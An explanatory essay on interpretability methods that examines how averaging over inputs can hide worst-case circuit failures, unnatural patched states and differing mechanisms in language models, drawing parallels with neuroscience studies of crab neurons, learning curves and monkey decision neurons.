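For each task, they took 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 "corrupted" ones and combined them into a million pairs. They ran the circuit on the ordinary input and replaced the contribution of every connection outside the circuit with its value on the corrupted input. They then compared the circuit's predictions with the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

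divergence = sum over all tokens of P(model) × log[P(model) / P(circuit)]

The divergence is 0 if the model and the circuit give every token the same probability. For the IOI circuit, the mean was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. If the model were certain that the next word is "Mary", a divergence of 5.15 would mean, with natural logarithms, that the circuit gives "Mary" a probability of about 1 in 170. A divergence of 14.64 would mean about 1 in 2.3 million.

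The corrupted inputs in the original studies differed from the ordinary ones in fewer ways. For IOI, the names changed but the place and the object stayed the same. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any corrupted input to go with any ordinary one, and then repeated the test with the original pairing:

| Circuit | Mean, any pairing | 99th percentile | Maximum | Mean, original pairing | 99th percentile | Maximum |
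|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

They defend the freer pairing by arguing that the published explanation of the IOI circuit doesn't mention the place or the object. If the explanation is complete, changing them outside the circuit should do no harm. This is a fair test of the explanation, but a harsher one than the original IOI study set. The divergence also covers every word in the vocabulary, whereas that study compared only the two names.

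The original pairing better illustrates how a mean can mislead. The mean of 5.15 under free pairing already suggests a problem. The original pairing's mean of 0.59 looks much better, even though its worst pair is more than 15 standard deviations above that mean.

In some of these failures, the circuit gets its own task wrong. In a prompt where Stephen and Jacob had fun at the house and Jacob gave away a necklace, the full model's top prediction for the recipient was "Stephen", but the circuit's was "Jacob". In the worst case under free pairing, where Sean gave a basketball to someone, the circuit ranked "them" above "Tiffany". This differs from the model's answer, but it doesn't show that the circuit confused the two people.

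The worst IOI inputs often involved romantic objects. Of the ten worst pairs under free pairing, four were about a kiss, two about a necklace and four about a basketball. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, so the researchers also grouped all the inputs by object, and the circuit again did especially badly at the extremes for kisses and necklaces. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are active in romantic contexts but inactive in most others. They did not test this, and it would not explain the basketball pairs. The dataset had only eight objects, so the circuit may do even worse on untested ones.

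For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs shared the same corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". In most of these, the circuit predicted "file" even though the word did not appear in the ordinary input. Something outside the circuit must therefore be able to strongly influence the choice of parameter.

The greater-than circuit was more robust. Even in its ten worst pairs under free pairing, its top answer matched the model's. The bad cases were also predictable. Most paired a sentence that had a late year, such as 1694, with a corrupted sentence whose year ended in 01. Only five two-digit endings are higher than 94, but almost any is higher than 01, so the correct predictions for the two sentences are very different.

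### How many inputs a percentile needs

A sample can't reveal the worst case in a population that the researcher hasn't fully tested, but it can bound a high percentile. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many inputs this takes, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The largest divergence among 59 independently drawn inputs is, with 95 percent confidence, at least as high as the true 95th percentile. It falls short only if all 59 divergences are below that percentile, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent.

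The largest of 59 values may be far above the 95th percentile, which makes it a loose limit. Drawing more inputs and using a lower-ranked value gives a tighter one. In general, for the p-th percentile (with p written as a fraction) and a safety margin ε, the limit is the k-th smallest of the n results, where k = (p + ε) × n, rounded up. This limit is too low if k or more of the results fall below the true percentile, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that.

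| Percentile | Safety margin | Confidence | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 4 points | 95% | 59 |
| 95th | 1 point | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 0.5 points | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99.9th | 0.05 points | 99.9% | 31,236 |

Each ordinary input appears in 1,000 of the million pairs in the free-pairing test, so the pairs do not count as a million independent inputs. The researchers suggest the cautious approach of treating them as 1,000 independent draws, which gives about 92 percent confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of 1 point. The guarantee covers only the population the inputs came from, so it does not extend to a ninth object.

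### States that no input produces

Researchers also insert averages into the network during an experiment, as well as using them to summarise results afterwards. The original IOI study disabled heads by replacing their activity with a mean, and a steering vector is a mean difference. An average of the activity produced by real inputs may not match the activity that any real input would produce.

An average can differ from every input behind it. For example, the mean of points spread evenly around a circle is the centre, which is not on the circle. If each point is a network's state on one input, then setting the network to the mean puts it in a state that no input produces. Neuroscientists had the same problem when they built model neurons from averaged measurements.

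Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patching can produce a state outside the natural range without any averaging. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that, with enough pairs of natural states, patching will produce states outside any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates.

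A small network from the same paper shows how such a state can mislead a researcher. Its state consists of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units. Each unit outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

- Unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than 0. Inputs of class A produce one of two states, and so do inputs of class B:

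| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, second kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, first kind: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not A |
| B, second kind: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not A |
| Mean of the two A states: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not A |

The network recognises the two kinds of A through different units. Their average resembles each kind too weakly for the network to recognise it as an A.

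Now steer from B to A. The mean A state minus the mean B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first kind of B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 output 0, unit 3 outputs 0.5, and the network answers "A". A researcher would probably conclude that the vector captures how the network recognises A. But unit 3 is silent on every natural input, so the vector got the right answer by a route that the network never uses. (The second kind of B also becomes an A, through unit 1.)

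Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an illusory direction that also worked through a dormant route, but they found it by searching for directions with large effects. The direction here came from subtracting one mean from another, without any search.

Such a state can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and an extra input from the context. The steered state still gives "A" when the extra input is below 0.75, but between 0.75 and 1 it gives "C", which no natural state would do in that range. Testing the vector only in contexts where the extra input is low would miss this.

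As a safeguard, they suggest moving the steered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. In the example, this removes the effect, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural range. The check is weaker than it looks, because the nearest mixture is the mean of the two A states, which no input produces either and which the network would not classify as an A anyway.

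Grant and colleagues examined mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and a version of distributed alignment search in real models, and all three produced states measurably outside the natural range. They stress that this does not make the methods invalid. If the unnatural part of a state has no effect on the next layer, it can't affect anything downstream. If it does have an effect, that matters less to someone who only wants to control a model than to someone who wants to explain how it normally works. They also found that adding a term to the training objective of distributed alignment search could bring the patched states closer to natural ones without losing accuracy, though a dormant route could still remain.

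### When the mean is the right number

For some questions, the mean is exactly what you need. If a company is deciding whether to apply a steering vector to a million requests, and gains on some requests make up for losses on others, then all that matters is the total:

total effect = number of inputs × mean effect

Populations A, B and C would all give a total of one million, so the company would have no reason to prefer one over another. Means also suit comparing two methods on a fixed benchmark, or guessing the effect on a random input when nothing else is known about it.

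This depends on the mix of inputs staying the same. Suppose that the component in B contributes 0 on ABBA prompts and 2 on BABA prompts, and that 90 percent of new prompts are ABBA. The mean falls from 1 to 0.2, although nothing in the model has changed. A researcher who had kept the subgroup means could have predicted this:

new mean = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2

Using the mean also assumes that gains make up for losses. If the behaviour is refusing to help with a dangerous request, extra reluctance on three requests does not make up for complying with a fourth. Population C would then be much worse than A, and the share of inputs that move the wrong way would be a better number to report than the mean.

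## Whether variation between inputs means different mechanisms

An automated search for a circuit usually returns a somewhat different one each time a researcher runs it on new inputs. Suppose a search on ABBA prompts and a search on BABA prompts return circuits that share only half of their connections. There are at least three possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once:

- Different mechanisms: the model works out the answer differently on the two kinds of prompt. This is heterogeneity.
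- Interchangeable circuits: the model has more connections than the task needs, so several subsets can do the same job, and the two searches picked different ones.
- Noise: each search estimates how much every connection matters from a limited sample of prompts, and the estimates came out differently.

They predict different results if the researcher investigates further:

| What the researcher does | Different mechanisms | Interchangeable circuits | Noise |
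|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the search on new prompts of the same kind | Circuits differ less than across kinds | Circuits can differ as much as across kinds | Circuits differ as much as across kinds |
| Uses many more prompts | The difference between kinds remains | The difference may remain | The difference shrinks |
| Runs each circuit on the other kind of prompt | It does worse than on its own kind | It does about as well | It does about as well, or as badly |
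| Swaps internal states between kinds | The swap can fail | The swap works | The swap works |

Most studies measure how similar two circuits are with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 72, then 128 connections appear in at least one of them, so the index is 72/128, or 0.56.

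### How much of the difference is noise

Méloux and colleagues calculated exact per-input effects for the connections in GPT-2 small, on the IOI and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. This variation is real, but it doesn't require different mechanisms, because the same mechanism can have a larger effect on some prompts than on others.

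With attribution patching, the quick slope-based estimate that most searches use instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Averaging over prompts reduces the uncertainty:

relative uncertainty of the mean = (standard deviation / mean) / √(number of prompts)

With 100 prompts, that gives 5 percent for a ratio of 0.5 and 10 percent for a ratio of 1. This is accurate enough to tell an important connection from a useless one. But a search has to set a cutoff among thousands of connections, and those near the cutoff have similar scores. If two of them have true scores of 1.00 and 0.97, chance largely determines which one is included in the circuit.

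To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the search each time. The Jaccard index between the resulting circuits averaged 0.56 across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, but it varied widely. For GPT-2 small, it was 0.67 on IOI and 1.00 on subject–verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb), while for one of the Llama models it was 0.33 on greater-than.

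Some of the low scores come from poor circuits. On average, circuits from the redrawn datasets gave a different answer from the full model on 44 percent of inputs. If two circuits both reproduce a model badly, the differences between them are weak evidence about how the model works. Some circuits were also so small that a single differing connection lowers the index noticeably. In a comparison of seven ways of running the search on the instruction-tuned Llama, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 connections. Two six-connection circuits that share five connections have an index of only 0.71.

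A more reassuring result comes from 330 circuits that they found for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small while varying the data and the settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of these circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80 percent of them. The circuits therefore all lay within the same small part of the network, but they differed in most of their details.

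Méloux and colleagues note that unstable circuits are to be expected if several circuits explain the model equally well, but that limited data and rough estimates could also cause the instability. More data seems to reduce it. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which studies image classification in CLIP, the overlap between repeated searches rose steadily with the number of images.

Better estimates help too, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found. The standard method moves the input from one prompt to another in small steps, averages the slope of the output over the steps, and multiplies by the total change in a connection's activity. Their method multiplies each slope by the change in that step. Suppose the activity rises by 3 in a first step with slope 1, and by 1 in a second step with slope 5:

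- Standard estimate: 4 × (1 + 5)/2 = 12
- Step-by-step estimate: 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8

If the slope is constant within each step, 8 is correct. The standard method gives too much weight to the second step, in which the activity hardly changed. In tests on four models, using separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the new method's circuits overlapped about as much as the standard method's, or more.

Wu and colleagues also explain why a circuit's faithfulness can vary wildly from prompt to prompt. Faithfulness is a ratio, and it becomes unstable when the full model's own effect is small. For example, if the full model's effect is 3.0 and the circuit's is 2.5, faithfulness is 83 percent. If the effects are 0.02 and 0.12, it is 600 percent, although the circuit is now much closer to the model. In their data, the most extreme scores usually came from prompts where the model's own effect was close to zero.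 (This can't explain the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found for the IOI circuit, because their measure doesn't divide by the model's effect.)

### One circuit for each prompt

None of this rules out real differences between prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) looked for them by tracing a separate circuit for each IOI prompt instead of averaging over prompts.

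At the end of an IOI prompt, a head compares what earlier components have written at the word "to" with what they have written at each name, and it attends to a name if the two match. Their method breaks these contributions into separate directions and removes the most important ones until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the "signals" that caused the head to attend there. Repeating the procedure on the heads that wrote those signals traces the circuit backwards through the model. This needs only one run of the model and no second prompt.

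The researchers wrote 100 prompts for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, 3,000 in all, and traced the ones that each model answered correctly. They then grouped the prompts by how much their circuits overlapped, counting a connection as shared only if it used the same direction in both circuits.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order into an ABBA group and a BABA group, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups based on wording, with little sign of a split by name order. Gemma-2-2B showed neither pattern clearly. So the property that divides one model's circuits may not divide another's.

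The Pythia groups can reflect quite minor differences. One wording has two people "working at" a place and another has them "commuting to" it, which adds a second "to" to the sentence. In the example examined, the two circuits were very similar, except that the "commuting to" circuit used head 4.5 (layer 4, head 5, counting from 0) at the later "to", apparently marking it as the one that introduces the recipient.

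### What head 9.9 receives

In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 is important on both sides of the split. It is one of the Name Movers, which copy the right name to the output. Franco and colleagues added up the signals this head receives at the word "to" and compared the sum for a typical ABBA circuit with the sum for a typical BABA circuit. The two sums had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions.

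They then had a language model describe the signals. Their BABA example was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as the second item in a parallel pair. The signal is also strong in computer code, such as when a variable ending in 2 follows one ending in 1. Head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attended to "Kelly".

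That can't work for an ABBA prompt, where the right name comes first. In the ABBA example, head 9.9 instead received signals with vaguer descriptions, such as one for tokens that repeat or mirror something earlier in a parallel structure. Franco and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small uses different mechanisms to send signals to the same head depending on the name order. They say the descriptions are only suggestive, since a language model wrote them.

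The opposite signals aren't enough to show two mechanisms. Suppose that GPT-2 always detects whether the repeated name came first or second, and then attends to the other position. This single mechanism would send head 9.9 opposite signals on ABBA and BABA prompts, because the repeated name comes second in ABBA and first in BABA.

The patching experiment in the original IOI study supports this reading for the last part of the circuit. When Wang and colleagues replaced the position signal on each prompt with the one from the opposite name order, the model came to favour the wrong name, so the later heads must respond consistently to both versions of the signal. But the earlier heads could compute the position differently for the two name orders. The circuit descriptions suggest that they do, since the ABBA circuit had no "first item" signal to mirror the "second item" one. The feature that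 Tan found to be active only on BABA prompts suggests the same. My best reading is that the two name orders share the later part of the circuit but partly differ in the earlier part, though none of these studies tested the earlier parts by swapping them.

### Circuits that differ but do the same job

Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each prompt, and the circuits grouped by sentence template. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, circuits overlapped heavily within each of two groups of templates and hardly at all between them. They argue that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because the number of templates is unlimited. That conclusion depends on the circuits doing different things, which low overlap doesn't establish.

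Makou and colleagues show how large the gap between structure and function can be. In their copying task, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four word-frequency bands or from a control mixture. Copying a rare word requires the same procedure as copying a common one, so any difference between the circuits for rare and common words needs another explanation.

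Running the search three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. At first sight, the circuits looked specialised. Rare words produced larger circuits in four of the five models, and circuits overlapped more within a band than between bands. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 15 percent of the connections found appeared in every condition.

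But the difference between bands was tiny compared with the difference between repeated searches. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Without the repeated searches, a researcher would have seen only the 0.366 average and could easily have concluded that the model handles rare words differently.

The circuits also worked outside their own bands. Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions, then added the ones that set a single band's circuit apart. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and 73.3 points on the others, so 97 percent of the benefit carried over. The smallest share for any model was 81 percent. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance in every model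 above 70 million parameters.

One result looks like an exception. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer bands scored 92.1 percent on common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7 percent on rare words. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the smaller ones. A second task, subject–verb agreement, supports their explanation, because rare words did not consistently produce larger circuits there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

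They also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94 percent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. However, the swap worked best late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the state probably already contains the answer. The result therefore shows that the model stores the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but not that it finds the answer in the same way.

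### Checking that the tests can find a difference

A test that never finds different mechanisms would have given the same results, so Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew the mechanisms were different. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

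Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying and disabling the other blocks damaged only the memorised answers, which confirmed that the two rules used different parts. The researchers then ran their usual search and tests on those six:

| | Same rule, repeated search | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Does the benefit carry over? | Almost completely | No |

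Given only the sizes of the circuits, we would expect an index of 0.14. The tests can detect a large difference between mechanisms, at least in a small model built to have one. They might still miss a subtle difference in an ordinary language model.

The way researchers score a circuit can also hide differences. Many studies use source-level scoring, which keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if any of them belongs to the circuit. Edge-level scoring keeps only the connections the search selected. If a head has 100 outgoing connections and the search selected one, source-level scoring keeps the other 99 as well.

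For the connections common to all five conditions, source-level accuracy exceeded edge-level accuracy by 22 points in the smallest Pythia model and 85 points in the largest. Source-level scoring can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. It could also make a circuit seem to work on another group of prompts when the connections the search selected would fail there.

Makou and colleagues state several limits to their study. They studied one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation, and relied mainly on one search method. Their transfer test could miss advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also treated each connection as the same at every position in the prompt, and did not look at the separate features it might carry.

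They did find one real effect of frequency, which is that the models reached their final answer in later layers when the word was rare. The researchers don't know why. So their results show that the differences between the circuits are poor evidence of different mechanisms, not that the models treat rare and common words identically.

### Why the studies can both be right

It is tempting to set Franco and colleagues against Makou and colleagues, since one study found different mechanisms within a task and the other did not. But they changed different things about the prompts and counted different things as a circuit:

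| Study | What differed between prompts | What counts as the same | Did circuits have to work on other prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Mainly the sample | Same connection | No |
| Franco and colleagues | Name order and wording | Same connection and direction | No |
| Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Same connection | Yes |

A model may benefit from using different cues when two names are reversed, because the answer changes position, but not when common words are replaced with rare ones. Whether mechanisms count as different also depends on the definition. If the same connection to head 9.9 carries one signal on ABBA prompts and another on BABA prompts, Makou and colleagues would count it as shared and Franco and colleagues would not. Franco and colleagues found that their groups became clearer when they compared connections instead of components, and clearer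 still when they included directions.

Not all differing circuits are interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits found with different choices of method, such as how to disable connections and how to measure the output. These circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, but they behaved differently from one another, with an agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.015, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed for each model, which may be why their circuits behaved much more alike.

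### Testing transfer in both directions

The most direct test of whether two circuits do the same job is to run each one on the other's prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, applied this test to 136 pairs of variants of the same task, in three models. The variants included IOI with two or three people, and sums with two or three numbers. A circuit failed only if random variation in the test prompts could not explain the size of its shortfall.

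| Which circuits worked on the other variant | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 7 | 0.45 |

The overlap between two circuits barely predicted whether both would transfer or only one. The seven pairs in the last row are the best evidence of different mechanisms, and they include IOI variants in all three models.

The 86 one-way cases are harder to interpret. A difference in circuit size, which may explain the asymmetry in Pythia, doesn't explain them, because Rai and colleagues compared circuits that each had 5 percent of the model's connections. One mechanism may include the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit from a group of three-number sums also worked on two-number sums, but the circuit from the two-number sums didn't work on the three-number sums. Or the mechanisms may be different but share some parts.

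A single circuit that works on both groups doesn't show that they share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with a task about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit. It had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Yet the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and the one found on the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit contained parts of both mechanisms, which its high scores did not reveal. Researchers therefore need to search for a circuit in each group separately before they test whether it transfers to the other.

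This requires knowing how to divide the prompts. Rai and colleagues tried to do so automatically by clustering prompts according to which connections mattered on each. For all seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the clusters largely separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the circuits from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. They treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, which seems right.

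### Swaps that give each mechanism its own answer

A swap is most informative when each possible mechanism predicts a different answer. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), researchers built pairs of prompts with this property to study how models look up facts in a list. Here is an invented example. The first prompt lists Ann with tea, Ben with milk, Cat with juice and Dan with water, in that order, and asks what Ann drinks. The second prompt asks what Cat drinks, and lists Cat in second place, with water. The researcher copies the relevant internal state from the second prompt into the first:

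| What the state contains | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The position in the list (second) | Milk |
| The name (Cat) | Juice |
| A pointer to the drink itself (water) | Water |
| Nothing that the model uses | Tea |

An earlier swap can show how the model was going to find the answer, whereas a late swap only carries over a finished answer. Repeating the earlier swap on many prompts and counting the answers would also show whether the model tends to use different mechanisms for different prompts.

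The counts could still mislead, because a model can use several mechanisms on the same prompt. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) studies how models choose between "he", "she" and "they". It uses swaps to measure what each of three mechanisms would predict, then combines the predictions in a weighted mixture. The mixture closely matched the models' actual probabilities, with similarity scores between 0.915 and 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing a mechanism lowered the score from 0.915 to 0.859 in one case but improved the match in another model.

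If a model blends mechanisms like this, two prompts can get different answers after a swap even though the same mechanisms are active on both, because a different one is slightly stronger on each. Sorting such prompts into groups with separate circuits would exaggerate the difference between them. The probabilities of all the possible answers would be a better guide than the top answer alone.

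## What neuroscience learned about averaging

Neuroscientists ran into many of these problems long before anyone patched a language model. They also study systems with many interacting parts, and they have traditionally handled noise by averaging their measurements. A set of model crab neurons and a dispute about monkeys' decisions show in detail how averaging can go wrong.

### An average neuron unlike the neurons behind it

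A neuron produces electrical pulses, called spikes, when charged atoms flow through channels in its membrane. Its conductance for sodium measures how easily sodium gets through, and it has other conductances for potassium and calcium. A computer model of a neuron requires a value for each conductance, which researchers usually got by measuring the same neuron in several animals and taking the mean.

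Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues tested this practice in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (2002). They had measured three potassium conductances in the same identifiable neuron from 22 crabs, and each varied about three- to fourfold. To see how such variation affects an average, they built 2,000 model neurons with five conductances drawn at random from wide ranges. Of these, 164 produced a slow wave of voltage with a single spike at its peak. They treated these 164 models as if they were recordings of one neuron in 164 animals and averaged each conductance. A new model built from the averages fired three spikes per wave instead of one.

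Two of the conductances explain the failure. Sodium current starts a spike, and one type of potassium current resets the cell afterwards. To fire a second spike on the same wave, the cell needs enough potassium current to recover from the first and enough sodium current to start another. If either conductance is low, it fires only once. In simplified form:

| | Low sodium | Medium sodium | High sodium |
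|---|---|---|---|
| **High potassium** | One spike | Several | Several |
| **Medium potassium** | One spike | Several | Several |
| **Low potassium** | One spike | One spike | One spike |

The one-spike cells form an L, and their average can easily fall in the space between its arms. One of the models had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in thousandths of a siemens per square centimetre). Another had 50 and 100. Both fired one spike. The point halfway between them is:

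((400 + 50)/2, (20 + 100)/2) = (225, 60)

A model with almost exactly these values, 229 and 60.2, fired more than one spike, though its other conductances were different too.

The L is not convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and the mean of points in a convex region always lies in that region. If the region is not convex, the mean can fall outside it, just as the mean of points spaced evenly around a circle is the centre, which is not on the circle.

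Reporting the spread as well as the mean would not have solved the problem. Golowasch and colleagues built 500 more models from values within one standard deviation of the mean, allowing for correlations between the conductances, and only 28 percent fired one spike. Histograms of each conductance would not have helped either, because neither conductance on its own split the 164 cells into two groups. The L appears only when both conductances are plotted for the same cell. Someone who measured sodium in one set of cells and potassium in another would learn only that both tend to be low. Similarly, a researcher who patches two attention heads on separate sets of prompts could miss how their effects depend on each other.

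Averaging worked for the other bursting cells. A model built from the average of all the two-spike cells fired two spikes, and models built from the averages of cells with more spikes also fired the matching number. Golowasch and colleagues say they do not know how often averaging fails in complex systems. Their example shows that it can fail even with perfect measurements, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because the position of the mean depends on the ranges from which they drew the conductances.

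### Differences that appear only under heat

Eve Marder, one of the researchers on that study, later studied how much real neurons vary. In *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023), she reports that any given property measured in single identified neurons varied two- to sixfold between animals. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) pointed out that averaging and other common ways of handling such data implicitly treat this variation as experimental noise. But the variation may be real even if it doesn't show in ordinary behaviour, because animals with very different conductances can produce much the same activity.

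To see whether it mattered, Marder's group warmed the crabs' nervous systems. Heat speeds up biological processes by different amounts. A process's Q10 is the factor by which it speeds up when the temperature rises by 10°C. If one channel has a Q10 of 2 and another has a Q10 of 3, 10°C of warming speeds up the second 1.5 times as much as the first, which could disrupt a rhythm that depends on their relative timing.

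The group recorded a three-part rhythm that drives muscles of the crab's stomach. Between 7 and 23°C, the rhythm sped up as it warmed but kept its pattern. At higher temperatures it became irregular and eventually "crashed", and the irregular activity looked different in each animal. Marder notes that these differences would be expected if the animals had different underlying conductances.

The temperature at which the rhythm crashed also varied from year to year. Nervous systems tested in 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity by 31°C, but those tested in 2012 and 2021, when the ocean was warmer, still had a robust rhythm at that temperature. At 11°C, the laboratory's standard temperature, all the animals looked normal.

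Since acclimation affects the crash point, the heat tests alone don't show that differences in conductance caused the different crashes. Researchers can separate the two effects in a model, where they set every conductance. In *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior* (Alonso and Marder, 2019), six model neurons had similar activity although their conductances differed by as much as threefold. When the researchers gradually removed one conductance at a time, the six could respond very differently. So differences in conductance are enough to produce differences in behavior that appear only when something disturbs the cell. Two language models, or two circuits, that agree on every ordinary prompt could also respond differently when disturbed.

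Marder's essay also describes the early study of neural circuits, when neuroscientists relied much more heavily on individual cases. They assumed that one clear example of a connection between two identified neurons would generalise. She suspects that some wiring diagrams drawn 60 or 70 years ago included results from only one or two observations. Generalising from so few examples was probably safer for whether a connection exists than for how strong it is, given how much the strengths turned out to vary.

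She does not want to go back to those days. The failures of averaging, she writes, "do not obviate the need for reliable statistical measures". What worries her is pooling individuals who differ in kind. Suppose half the people in a brain-scanning study activate one area during a task and the other half activate a different one. The mean will show both areas active, which is true of nobody in the study. (Finding out how many people show each pattern takes an estimate of prevalence.)

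### Averaged learning curves

Averaging can also change the apparent shape of a process over time. When a group of animals learns a task, their average performance usually rises smoothly, but William Estes warned in 1956 that a group's learning curve need not have the same form as its members' curves. Suppose eight animals each jump from 10 to 90 percent correct in a single session, one in session 1, another in session 2, and so on. The group average then climbs by a steady 10 points per session, as if each animal were improving gradually.

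Real animals often learn in roughly this way. In 2004, Gallistel and colleagues examined individual records from several kinds of conditioning experiment and found that most animals went quite abruptly from little or no response to near their final level. The group curve looked gradual because the onset varied from animal to animal.

In this case, looking at the individual records was enough to settle the question, because an animal's responses are easy to count. A single neuron's activity during a single decision is much harder to interpret.

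### Ramps or steps

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey brain involved in planning eye movements. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots, some of which move together to one side, and then looks at one of two targets to report the direction. Many LIP neurons respond to one particular target. Averaged over many trials, such a neuron's activity ramps up before the monkey chooses that target, and ramps faster when the motion is stronger.

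For years, most researchers took the ramp as a sign that the neuron was adding up evidence. In their account, known as drift-diffusion, a quantity changes from moment to moment like this:

next value = current value + drift + random change

The drift depends on the strength of the motion, and the monkey decides when the value reaches a threshold. But sudden jumps at different times on different trials would also produce a ramp. Suppose a neuron jumps from 10 to 30 spikes per second at a random time between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the dots appear. Compare it with a neuron whose rate drifts upwards with random fluctuations (the numbers are invented):

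| Time (ms) | Average rate, both neurons | Variance between trials if it jumps | Variance between trials if it drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 15 | 75 | 25 |
| 400 | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| 500 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| 600 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The two neurons have identical averages but different variances. The jumping neuron's variance peaks when half of the trials have jumped, while the drifting neuron's variance keeps growing.

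Nobody can observe a neuron's underlying firing rate directly. A neuron with a rate of 20 spikes per second produces an average of one spike in 50 milliseconds, and the timing of spikes is close to random. Under the usual model of that randomness, such a neuron is silent in 37 percent of 50-millisecond windows, compared with 61 percent at 10 spikes per second and 22 percent at 30. A researcher looking at one trial can't tell whether the rate jumped or climbed gradually, which is why neuroscientists average over trials. Averaging also made it possible to extract small, consistent brain responses from scalp recordings. However, it discards the variation between trials that could help explain behaviour, as Nobre and van Ede (2020) note in *Under the Mind's Hood*.

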